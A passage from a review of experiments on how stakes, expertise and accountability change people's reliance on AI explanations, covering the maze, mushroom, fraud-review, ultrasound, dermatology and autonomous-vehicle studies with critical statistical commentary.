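Each person experienced both bonuses, which may have exaggerated the effect of money. After earning 50 cents a maze, people may have seen little point in working for 1 cent. A loan officer's incentives rarely change so abruptly, and she can't compare two rates of pay for the same decision.

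Vasconcelos and colleagues varied both the bonus and the explanation, so they could have tested whether the stakes changed the explanation's effect. But they analysed the two in separate statistical models. They therefore report that each reduced overreliance, but not whether the highlighting helped more, less or equally when a correct answer was worth 50 times as much.

Their first study used the same large mazes and the same highlighting but offered no bonus. In that study, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 6 times as high without the highlighting as with it, compared with about 12 times in the study with bonuses. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely and the participants were different people, so the highlighting's effect may not have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank when people had some money at stake.

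In the same project, the effect of an explanation depended heavily on its form. When the AI gave its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), people followed about as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation, since the list was hard to check against the maze. When the highlighted path changed colour after passing through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. A maze whose explanation reveals every error is close to the best possible case for explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a version of the project with questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped it early because the effects looked small. They think the articles were too easy to skim.

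### Why the two results might differ

Higher stakes seem to have made people more careful with mazes but more willing to defer to the AI with X-rays, most likely because extra effort was more useful in the mazes. Anyone willing to spend the time can check an exit by tracing the path, even without highlighting. In Johnson's task, participants had to judge whether a spine was "strongly" bent or a bone shape atypical. They could look at the picture for another minute and still be unsure, and a recommendation alone gave them nothing to check.

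People in these experiments also had different reasons to think the AI knew better. Vasconcelos and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 80% because people in pilot studies had solved 83.5% of the mazes, easy and hard, on their own. In Johnson's experiment, people's accuracy rose as they agreed with the AI more often, which suggests it was generally better at the task than they were. If worried participants had noticed this during practice, they would have had good reason to defer to the AI.

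The way people were paid may also have mattered. In the maze experiment, every correct answer earned money, so catching an error always earned a person 50 cents. In Johnson's experiment, catching one more error could raise a person's pay only if they were already close to a threshold or above it.

The simplest alternative explanation is that one of the results is due to chance. Johnson's is more doubtful because it comes from 52 people, is barely significant and went against his prediction. To test the account based on checking, researchers could repeat his experiment with more people and show half of each group which symptoms the AI had relied on. If the account is right, higher stakes should increase overreliance among people who don't see this information and reduce it among those who can use it to find mistakes.

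### Penalties for misjudging mushrooms

Unlike Vasconcelos and colleagues, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues varied penalties and explanations in combination. They asked 360 people in the US and UK to decide whether mushrooms were edible or poisonous. Nearly 89% said they knew little or nothing about identifying mushrooms.

Participants first trained on five mushrooms. For each one, they saw the probability that the AI assigned to its prediction and a SHAP chart of how much each feature contributed to that prediction. One group saw a fixed chart, while the other could edit the mushroom's features and watch the chart and the probability change.

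Participants then judged 20 new mushrooms without any on-screen help. For each one, they could answer "edible" or "poisonous", or hand the decision to the AI without knowing its answer. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues call the share of decisions a person hands over "demonstrated trust". Participants earned 15 points for a correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. For a wrong answer, they lost 10 points in the low-risk group and 25 in the high-risk group. They learned the result after each decision.

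On average, people handed over 35% of the decisions. This was a poor strategy, because they were wrong in 44.8% of the cases they kept, while the AI was wrong in about 20% of the cases they gave it. The expected scores for 20 mushrooms show what this cost them:

| | Penalty of 10 points | Penalty of 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hand every decision to the AI | 200 | 140 |
| Decide every case alone, with average accuracy | 76 | −58 |

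Handing over every decision is better in both columns, and by a wider margin under the larger penalty. Someone who wanted the most points and knew both error rates would therefore have handed over every decision under either penalty.

Neither the penalty nor the kind of explanation had a significant effect on how often people handed over a decision. The difference between the two kinds of explanation also did not depend significantly on the penalty (p = 0.86). However, the published variances are consistent with a real change of up to about 13 percentage points in either direction.

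For stated trust after the task, however, the effect of the interactive chart did depend on the penalty, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Abbaspour Onari and colleagues looked for the source of this result by comparing the two kinds of explanation overall and the two penalties overall, and found no significant difference. Such comparisons can't locate an interaction, which is a difference between particular combinations of chart and penalty. Because the p-value is so close to 0.05 and the paper includes several tests, the finding is best treated as tentative until a new experiment tests it.

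Participants in the experiment learned the size of their penalty only after they had finished with the charts, so the stakes couldn't have made them study the charts more carefully. Closer study is the main way higher stakes might make an explanation more useful. There was also no group without explanations. The experiment can therefore test whether the stakes change the difference in effect between two versions of a SHAP chart that participants had already seen, but not whether they change the effect of having an explanation.

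### One serious mistake

Stakes also depend on which mistakes an AI makes. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, it wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. For the rest, it made no mistakes.

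The mistake was either severe or mild, according to ratings that 117 other people had given the images beforehand. At the end, participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe mistakes and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. The difference was larger when the mistake came last, with averages of 2.72 for severe mistakes and 3.35 for mild ones. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." An explanation of how often a system is right would probably not reassure this person, who was thinking about what an error could do.

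Freel and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that severe, late mistakes damage trust more in the military setting. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military groups, a statistically significant drop, and by 0.55 points in the social media groups, which was not significant. Finding a significant drop in only one setting does not show that the two drops differ. In the overall analysis, the setting had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with the severity and timing of the mistake.

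The effects of severity are modest too. Freel and colleagues report an effect size that would mean severity explained about 4% of the variation in trust, but their test statistic implies only about 1%. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

Participants only watched and rated, and were paid the same whatever ratings they gave. The AI gave no explanations, but the experiment has a practical lesson for researchers who test them. These researchers often ask about trust only once, after the last case. If the AI makes a serious error in that case, ratings could fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Randomly ordering the cases would spread this effect evenly across the groups.

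### Prison sentences and meal plans

The largest difference in stakes among the five experiments was between two written scenarios. In one, a court uses an AI to help determine or to set a prison sentence. In the other, a meal service uses one to create a customer's meal plan. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, wrote 128 versions of these scenarios by varying seven features, each with two possibilities:

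- whether the stakes were high (prison) or low (meals)
- whether a person or the AI made the final decision
- whether data scientists or an automated process had built the model
- whether anyone could examine the model and understand why it had made a decision
- whether information about its training and testing was available
- whether its recommendations for other people were available
- whether it gave its level of confidence

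The final sample, which excluded people who failed attention checks, was 320 people. Each had read one scenario about prison and one about meals, so each version received five ratings. Participants saw the stakes as clearly higher in the prison scenario. When asked how stressful a bad outcome would be for the person affected, they gave an average of 6.3 out of 7 for the prison sentence and 3.7 for the meal plan.

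Participants rated the process as less trustworthy when it led to a prison sentence than when it led to a meal plan (2.0 against 2.4 out of 4). They also rated it less technically competent and liked it less in the prison case, but expected it to be equally consistent in both settings.

Participants rated a model as more trustworthy when they knew that people could examine and understand it than when it was a black box, 2.4 against 2.1. This advantage did not differ significantly between high-stakes decisions about prison sentences and low-stakes ones about meal plans, which at first sight is evidence against the critics. One participant disagreed, writing that not knowing why you had received a life sentence was much worse than not knowing why you had received a taco when you wanted pizza.

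Ashoori and Weisz don't give the size of the interaction, but a rough estimate from their other figures is that the advantage of an understandable model would have had to differ by about 0.17 points between the two settings to be significant. Since the advantage was only 0.3 points, it could have been substantially larger for prison sentences without the difference being significant.

Even a clear result would be hard to apply to explanations. Participants read that the model's decisions could be understood, but they never saw a reason for any particular sentence, so they couldn't find one convincing, confusing or wrong. Ashoori and Weisz had also planned to measure how well people understood the process, but they dropped that scale because answers to its two items were only weakly related.

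Prison sentences and meal plans differ in much more than their stakes. Many participants objected that an AI lacks the empathy or moral judgment to sentence someone, but nobody raised this objection about meals. Some of the distrust may therefore reflect a view about who should judge other people, and might be just as strong if the court were imposing a small fine. Comparing a small fine with a long prison sentence would change the stakes while keeping the subject roughly the same.

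### How many test the effect of explanations

| Experiment | How the stakes rose | Did explanations vary? | What the researchers measured | What changed with higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 52 people | Bonus of up to £4.50 instead of £1.50, and a story about a fatal disease instead of a mild one | No, there were none | Accuracy, reliance, time, stated trust | People followed more wrong advice and took longer; stated trust did not differ |
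| Vasconcelos and colleagues, study 4, 114 people | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze | Yes: highlighted path or none | Overreliance | People followed fewer wrong suggestions |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, 360 people | Penalty of 25 points instead of 10 | Yes: interactive or fixed chart | Decisions handed to the AI, stated trust | No significant overall change in either |
| Freel and colleagues, 364 people | Severe instead of mild error; military instead of social media role | No, there were none | Stated trust | Trust was lower after severe errors, especially late ones; the role had no significant overall effect |
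| Ashoori and Weisz, 320 people | Prison sentence instead of meal plan | Only in the description: understandable model or black box | Ratings of the process | People rated the process as less trustworthy |

Two of the five studies report testing whether the stakes changed the effect of explanations or of an understandable model. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues compared two versions of one explanation, and Ashoori and Weisz only described a model as understandable. None of the five studies reports whether higher stakes change the effect of seeing an explanation rather than none, so they leave the critics' main claim about explanations largely untested.

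These experiments give reason to doubt that stakes affect stated trust and behaviour in the same way. In Johnson's experiment, people's reliance changed while their ratings stayed the same. In the two experiments with the clearest effects on ratings, participants had no decisions to make. People's answers to a questionnaire may therefore reflect how serious a situation sounds without showing how they act when they have something to gain or lose.

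Even the high stakes in these experiments were small or imaginary, so the results can't establish that people would respond in the same direction when a patient's health or a borrower's home depends on the decision. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their own task low-stakes and say their findings may not generalise to settings such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend.

The quickest next step would be to reanalyse the maze data, adding one term to the statistical model to test whether the bonus changed the effect of the highlighting. The answer would probably be imprecise. Judging by the published intervals, the test could detect only a large change, in which the highlighting altered the odds of following a wrong suggestion about three times as much at one bonus as at the other. Detecting a smaller change would require a larger experiment.

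## Professionals using explanations, and the people their decisions affect

Most of the people who judged mushrooms, mazes and imaginary loans knew little about the subject, and their jobs didn't depend on the answers. A sonographer or a fraud analyst can check an explanation against years of experience. Application-grounded studies, which give the intended users their real task, can show whether this experience changes an explanation's effect. Only about 5% of evaluations of explainable AI are of this kind, according to reviews cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025).

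### More confidence without more trust

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians judged 65 images at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first without AI, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the AI's training data.

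The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, but this second drop was not statistically significant. Six clinicians did better with explanations than without, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Based on the ten individual changes, the 95% interval for the average effect of explanations runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7.

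Much of this variation seems to come from how closely people followed the AI. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days. One clinician's estimates fell within the AI's suggested range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement with the AI to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. As in the house-price experiment, people could improve simply by moving closer to the AI's estimates.

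Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance on numerical advice by the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's estimate as a share of the gap between their first estimate and the AI's. If a clinician first says 200 days, the AI says 180 and the clinician then says 187, the weight is 13/20, or 0.65. The average weight in the study was also 0.65 without explanations and rose to 0.71 with them, but the difference was not significant.

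Stated trust did not rise either. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. The clinicians did become slightly more confident in their own estimates. By the end of the study, they were also less comfortable with the idea of using such an AI in their practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3). The explanations may not have caused this drop, since the clinicians had also seen many of the AI's estimates by then.

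These participants were professionals but not experts at this task. Sonographers normally measure the fetus and compare the result with a growth chart, and they aren't trained to judge age by eye. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations lowered some people's trust because they didn't match the way clinicians reason. By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists' trust and confidence rose when an AI explained its diagnoses in text and highlighted regions of the image. The two results may be compatible if those explanations resembled dermatologists' own reasoning, as the title suggests. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and AI systems, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

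Kraft and colleagues found more benefit from transparency. Eight professional scorers searched overnight recordings from a German clinic for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when they diagnose sleep disorders. An AI suggested where arousals began, either as a black box or with additional information, including its confidence at each moment and the signals that had influenced it most. Scorers had its help either from the start or only when they reviewed their finished work.

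In the review, scorers identified individual arousals better with the transparent version than with the black box, by a median of about 30%, but the transparent version took longer to use. Most scorers preferred to have help from the start, which was faster. Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

The 30% is hard to attribute to the explanations. Each combination of timing and transparency used a different patient recording and came at a different point in the sequence, so differences between patients, or practice, could have contributed. The study also judged accuracy against the clinic annotations used to train the AI, so scorers who accepted more of its suggestions would tend to look more accurate. Kraft and colleagues warn that one of their scores may reflect trust or compliance and not necessarily improvement.

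Their overall chart of the AI's reasoning also gave scorers a reason to be cautious. It ranked breathing movements and pulse as the most important signals, although clinical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain-wave signal. The AI may have relied most on breathing and pulse, or the chart may have misrepresented what it relied on. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that their method could distort the importance of some signals. A scorer's willingness to adopt the system doesn't show whether the chart was accurate.

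### A more realistic experiment gives a different answer

Using professionals doesn't guarantee a realistic test. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, revisited an experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which three professional analysts reviewed online orders for credit card fraud. Jesus and colleagues had found that an AI's risk scores made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and that explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave the same three analysts orders they had not seen before, but made the experiment more like the analysts' normal work.

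| | Original experiment | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Sham explanations for comparison | None | Random facts, irrelevant facts |
| Orders per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |

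They also asked the analysts the same questions in every condition and interviewed them afterwards.

The new measure of correctness weights each mistake by its type and the value of the order. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a genuine order brings the shop four times its value, once for the order and three times for the customer's future purchases. Declining a genuine order loses the sale half the time and the future purchases 10% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value, or $80 on a $100 order. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, or $300 on a $100 order, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. The total of these losses divided by the revenue from perfect decisions gives the share of revenue lost.

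The analysts worked with the order data alone, with the AI's risk score, or with the score and a list of the six facts that most influenced it. Three methods generated these lists: TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP), TreeInterpreter and LIME. The sham explanations looked similar but listed random facts about the order, or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What analysts saw | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
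|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Score and random facts | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

The risk score saved time and improved accuracy. Much of the time saved came from fewer escalations, each counted as ten extra minutes. Adding real explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and two of the three explanation methods made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts' decisions were about as good with sham explanations as with real ones.

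Accuracy can be misleading here. An analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition of the experiment, but would let through every fraud. Analysts using LIME were the most accurate and also lost the most revenue, because they declined fewer genuine customers but missed more fraud. The differences in lost revenue were not statistically significant, but a researcher who judged explanations by accuracy alone could recommend the one that costs the shop most.

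The change of measure doesn't account for the new conclusion, since the explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either. The more realistic rate of fraud may have mattered, because analysts who expect few frauds could make poor decisions when half the orders are fraudulent. The option to escalate, the analysts' previous experience with explanations, or chance could also be responsible. Amarasinghe and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say which one, if any, reversed the result.

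They also can't rule out a modest benefit. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders, and all three analysts went through the conditions in the same sequence, with explanations after the risk score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on.

The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, compared with 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with sham explanations than with real ones, so they could evidently tell the difference. But they didn't escalate more orders when they felt less sure, and their decisions got no worse. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had asked only for ratings, the real explanations would have looked clearly worthwhile.

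### What medical training changes

The fraud and ultrasound studies had no lay participants for comparison. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested both lay people and doctors in two experiments on skin diagnosis. In the first, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin conditions.

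Every participant used an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a paragraph written by a language model. The paragraph had the largest effect on the public, for better and for worse:

| Change in the public's accuracy | Prediction alone | Prediction and written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
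| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation therefore added 4.8 points to the gain from good advice and 6.5 points to the damage from bad advice. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs, so people who read the explanation still improved by about 2.9 points more overall, but the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly on this measure.

The paragraph would do more harm than good if each mistake caused by bad advice was more than about 3.7 times as serious as a mistake that good advice would have prevented (10 × 4.8 against 2 × 6.5). That is plausible for skin cancer, where a false reassurance can delay treatment and a false alarm may only mean an unnecessary appointment. The better display can therefore depend on the stakes even if everyone behaves exactly as they did in the experiment.

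The physicians reacted differently. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and seeing its predictions raised this by 21.5 points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. The written explanation produced the smallest improvement of the four displays, 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Xu, says clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people may use the explanation to form their opinion.

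This account is plausible, but the physicians also had very little accuracy to lose. If the cases the AI got wrong were as hard as the others, the physicians' accuracy could have fallen by at most 11.5 points, even if they had abandoned every right answer in those cases. That is about half the drop among members of the public who read the written explanation. Xu and colleagues state that the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

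They therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if that person was right only in cases the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13. But the measure doesn't separate following bad advice from lacking the knowledge to do better without it, because a student who ignored the AI completely would also count as deferential if they couldn't diagnose the cases it got wrong.

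The written explanation may also have helped the physicians judge when they were right. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy when they had the explanation, compared with 0.08 when they worked without the AI. For the public, the explanation weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. A physician who can tell when she might be wrong can order a test or ask a specialist, so an explanation could be useful to her even if it doesn't make her first diagnosis more accurate.

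Experience did not always protect physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, in which Xu's department (Columbia DBMI) describes the research, they deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' earlier finding that deciding first reduces overreliance, but in Spillner and colleagues' experiment with student records, deciding first increased it.

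### Expertise is not stakes

The skin experiments don't show that people use explanations more carefully when decisions matter. Although physicians normally make serious decisions, no patient was waiting for the result in either experiment. The physicians knew more than the public and had a different task, but neither group had much to lose.

| | Little to lose | Much to lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Lay person** | Judging photographs in an online study | Deciding whether to see a doctor about her own mole |
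| **Physician** | Judging photographs in an online study | Diagnosing the patient in front of her |

Xu and colleagues compared people who all had low stakes in the decision. Critics of low-stakes studies want to know what happens when the same person goes from low stakes to high. The physician in the study is an expert with nothing at stake, while the woman examining her own mole has a lot at stake and no medical training, so neither can stand in for the other.

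The same limitation applies to the other studies of professionals. The sonographers looked at stored images, the sleep scorers at recordings from 2021 and 2022, and the fraud analysts at orders from 2019. In medicine, such an experiment is called a *reader study*. It lets researchers show everyone the same cases and compare each answer with a known result. In a clinic, the correct answer may take months to emerge, and researchers couldn't deliberately include cases that the AI gets wrong.

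The fraud analysts said they had reviewed orders just as they would for a client, but one found the experiment much less stressful because there were far fewer orders to review in the time. Some analysts may also have checked the facts in the explanations more thoroughly than they would have at work. If so, the lower pressure made them use explanations more carefully, whereas critics of low-stakes studies usually worry that participants will be less careful. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted the revenue each mistake would have cost, but no shop lost any money.

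Expertise also has no consistent effect on how much people benefit from explanations. Kraft and colleagues cite a study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and did not significantly help experienced ones. Nicolson and colleagues found no relationship between years of experience and benefit, though with ten people they could have detected only a very strong one. Researchers therefore can't work out the effect of stakes by adjusting results from lay people for expertise.

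A better test would study the same professionals both when their decisions affect people and when they don't. A hospital that already used a diagnostic AI could randomly show or hide the AI's explanations while physicians treated patients as usual. The same physicians could then judge stored cases with and without explanations, as in a reader study. If explanations had the same effect in both settings, the hospital would have good reason to rely on reader studies when choosing between similar explanations.

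### When professionals have to answer for a decision

Physicians usually don't suffer medical harm from their own mistakes, but they may have to defend them in court. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) cites research on "defensive medicine", in which physicians order extra tests or refer patients elsewhere to reduce their legal risk. Physicians often misjudge this risk, so their behaviour depends on their beliefs about the law as well as the law itself.

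Regardless of how good an AI's explanation is, these beliefs could make a physician defer to the AI, as with the loan officer who expected more blame for overruling the AI than for following it. They could also make her ignore it if she expects to be held responsible either way.

Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians, ranging from second-year residents to experienced clinicians. They showed each one a picture of an imaginary system that recommended drug doses, and asked what would make them confident in it and what mistakes they expected from the computer and from physicians. They left legal risk out of these questions to avoid prompting the physicians to mention it. The physicians thought their own clinical judgment was still the best protection for patients and themselves, but they worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. They also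 didn't know how such a system might change what they should write in a patient's record, or whom they should tell about a possible error.

An explanation can become part of that record. Suppose an AI recommends a high dose, citing the severity of an infection. The physician disagrees and prescribes less, and the patient gets worse. A lawyer could use the stored explanation to argue that the system had warned her. A physician who knows this might accept the high dose against her judgment, or write a long note to justify a lower one. A reader study would miss both reactions because nobody will examine the participants' records. Mansi and Riedl recommend that AI systems show physicians how their notes and audit records could be used in a legal case.

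The interviews show what ten physicians expected from a hypothetical system. They can't establish how often fear of blame would change a real prescription, or whether it would make physicians follow the AI more or less. They do identify this fear as a pressure that none of the experiments with professionals created.

Employers also affect what a professional is accountable for. The fraud analysts said that managers often give them guidance on current goals, which can differ between clients and between Black Friday and quieter times of year. Whether an analyst's reliance on the AI is appropriate may therefore depend on her instructions. For example, she may be right to skip explanations when told to clear a backlog, but not in a normal week.

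Accountability is easier to study than danger to patients because researchers can create it without putting anyone at risk. In a reader study, they could tell half the physicians that a senior colleague would question them about their decisions, and then have the colleague do so. If explanations affected the two groups' decisions differently, this would be direct evidence that accountability matters, even with stored cases.

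### People who can't refuse the system

Professionals can decide how much weight to give the AI, but the people their decisions affect often have no such choice. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven people who develop AI systems or manage their development, and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Five of the decision subjects had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services.

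Both groups associated trust with having something to lose, and not only money or health. One person described feeling vulnerable when a dating app's recommendations seemed to imply that he or she was ugly. Deducting a few cents from a bonus can't reproduce that kind of loss.

Several interviewees did not separate trust in an AI from trust in the people around it. One job applicant said employers should at least tell candidates that they use such a system. Another distrusted decisions that a person and a machine made together, because it was unclear what each contributed and which took priority. Better explanations of the AI's output would not help this applicant much unless they also covered the employer's part in the decision.

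One of the AI developers pointed out that users may follow an AI's recommendations because they "have no other solutions". This applies even more to a job applicant. If every employer in her field screens applications with AI, applying shows that she needs a job but reveals almost nothing about whether she trusts the AI.

She can still expect the system to treat her fairly or suspect that it won't, and this attitude fits Lee and See's definition of trust even if she can't refuse. Her attitude can affect the choices she does have, such as how much information to volunteer, whether to look for another employer, and whether to accept a rejection. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who changes doctors because an AI-based recommendation seems unfair. Her trust matters more in practice when more of these choices are realistic.

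The interviewees disagreed about whether explanations help. Three developers thought explaining a recommendation could affect trust by helping people estimate its quality. Others doubted this, and one observed that people trust planes and cars without knowing how they work inside. Two decision subjects found explanations too complex. A third argued that anyone with time to go through them would have made the decision without the AI. Decision subjects wanted influence. One wished for a chance to negotiate and point out things the system had missed, and others felt like "statistics" or thought the AI had filtered them out.

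Vereschak and colleagues conclude that decision subjects don't see how transparency could affect their trust, partly because they usually can't act on the information. The conclusion rests on a few people's remarks, and the researchers recruited partly among friends and colleagues. Four of the seven decision subjects had backgrounds in computing or engineering, so people with less technical knowledge might find explanations even harder to follow. The researchers also didn't compare how these people reacted to the same decision with and without an explanation, so the interviews are better evidence of what decision subjects want than of how explanations affect them.

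### Explanations for accepting a decision or contesting it

When a system treats someone wrongly, the explanation that most increases their trust may not be the one that best helps them contest the decision. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because its records list her income as £30,000 when she earns £45,000. One letter says that an advanced system carefully assessed her application against fair criteria. Another gives the income figure the lender used and explains how to correct it. The first letter may leave her with more trust in the lender, but only the second reveals the mistake.

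To see how to measure the difference, suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants, 20 of them wrongly. After the reassuring letter, 10 people appeal, including 2 of the wrongly refused applicants. After the specific letter, 20 people appeal, including 14 of the wrongly refused applicants.

| | Reassuring letter | Specific letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused applicants who appeal | 2 of 20 (10%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
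| Rightly refused applicants who appeal | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

The reassuring letter does not help people tell whether the decision was wrong, since applicants in both groups are equally likely to appeal. The specific letter helps most of the wrongly refused applicants and slightly reduces pointless appeals. The reassuring letter could easily score better on a questionnaire about trust, or look better to a bank that counted only complaints.

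More appeals are not always better. Columbia DBMI describes patients who arrive convinced of a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find out what is wrong. An explanation that gave people unjustified confidence to challenge correct decisions would waste their time and could lead some to refuse treatment they need.

The specific letter also doesn't help applicants if nobody at the lender can change the decision. Researchers who test explanations for people affected by decisions should count how many wrong decisions the lender reverses, as well as how many people appeal. If 14 people spot the error in their records and the lender refuses each of them again, the explanation was accurate and understandable but left them no better off.

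## What explanations do for passengers in autonomous vehicles

Unlike the professionals in those studies, a passenger in an autonomous vehicle could be physically harmed by his own wrong judgment. If the car makes a serious mistake, he has a few seconds at most to notice it and may have no steering wheel or brake to correct it with. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) names Tesla and Waymo among the companies that already build explanations into their cars.

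Suppose a passenger is reading in the back of a driverless car travelling at 30 miles an hour. A pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans, and the car brakes hard. The car could give the passenger many different explanations, or none.

### What a passenger can do with an explanation

The explanation comes when the car is already braking, so the passenger couldn't act on it in time even if he could tell that the reason was wrong. Under the checking rule, studying the explanation during the emergency has no benefit, however much he stands to lose. The explanation can only affect what he does afterwards.

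A passenger might go back to his phone, watch the road, or ask the car to stop and let him out. The following week he might book another ride or take the bus. Researchers can observe these choices, but none depends only on trust. He may ride again because no bus runs at that hour, or stay in the car because he doesn't want to get out on a busy road. Colley, Krauss and colleagues (2021) expect passengers to spend their journeys on activities such as reading, and to want information especially in critical situations, such as when a pedestrian crosses unexpectedly. A passenger may therefore be on his phone and unprepared for an explanation when he most wants one.

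Where people choose to sit may also show how much they trust the car. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) describes a questionnaire that asked people where they would sit in an ordinary car, an autonomous car without explanations and an autonomous car with them. Of those who chose a different seat in the autonomous car without explanations than in the ordinary one, 87.5% did so because they didn't fully trust the autonomous car and wanted to be able to take control. Of those who changed seats again once the car gave explanations, 83.3% said they felt relieved and relaxed.

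Both percentages exclude everyone who would have stayed in the same seat, so they don't show how common the change was. The direction of a move is also ambiguous. A person may move to the back because she no longer feels the need to watch the controls, or because back seats are safer in a crash.

### Passengers and drivers

Many experiments on "autonomous" cars concern drivers, not passengers. On the standard scale of driving automation, a person at level 2 may take her hands off the wheel but must watch the road. At level 3 she may do other things as long as she is ready to take over. She is a passenger only from level 4, where nobody expects her to drive.

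A driver needs information that helps her decide whether to intervene. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations using multiple In-vehicle displays for takeover request*, by Lee, Hong and colleagues, is one study of explanations that accompany a request to take over. Such an explanation may still be good if it makes a driver slightly nervous, because she may be more alert, but a passenger gains nothing from being nervous during the ride.

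In 2015, Koo and colleagues put drivers in a simulator with automatic braking and played a message just before the car braked. A "how" message described the action ("The car is braking"), and a "why" message gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). According to *Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025), drivers who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Drivers preferred "why" messages and drove better with them. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

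For a driver, that last result is a trade-off between safety and comfort. A passenger has no driving to improve, so he might experience only the discomfort. But his discomfort could also be milder, since the driver's may have come from listening to a long message while preparing to act. The experiment had no passengers, so it didn't test either possibility.

### The choices in a driving explanation

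A designer who writes an explanation for the man on his phone has to make at least five choices.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the car is doing: "Braking" | What and why: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" |
| Detail | General: "Stopping for a road user" | Specific: "Stopping for a pedestrian" |
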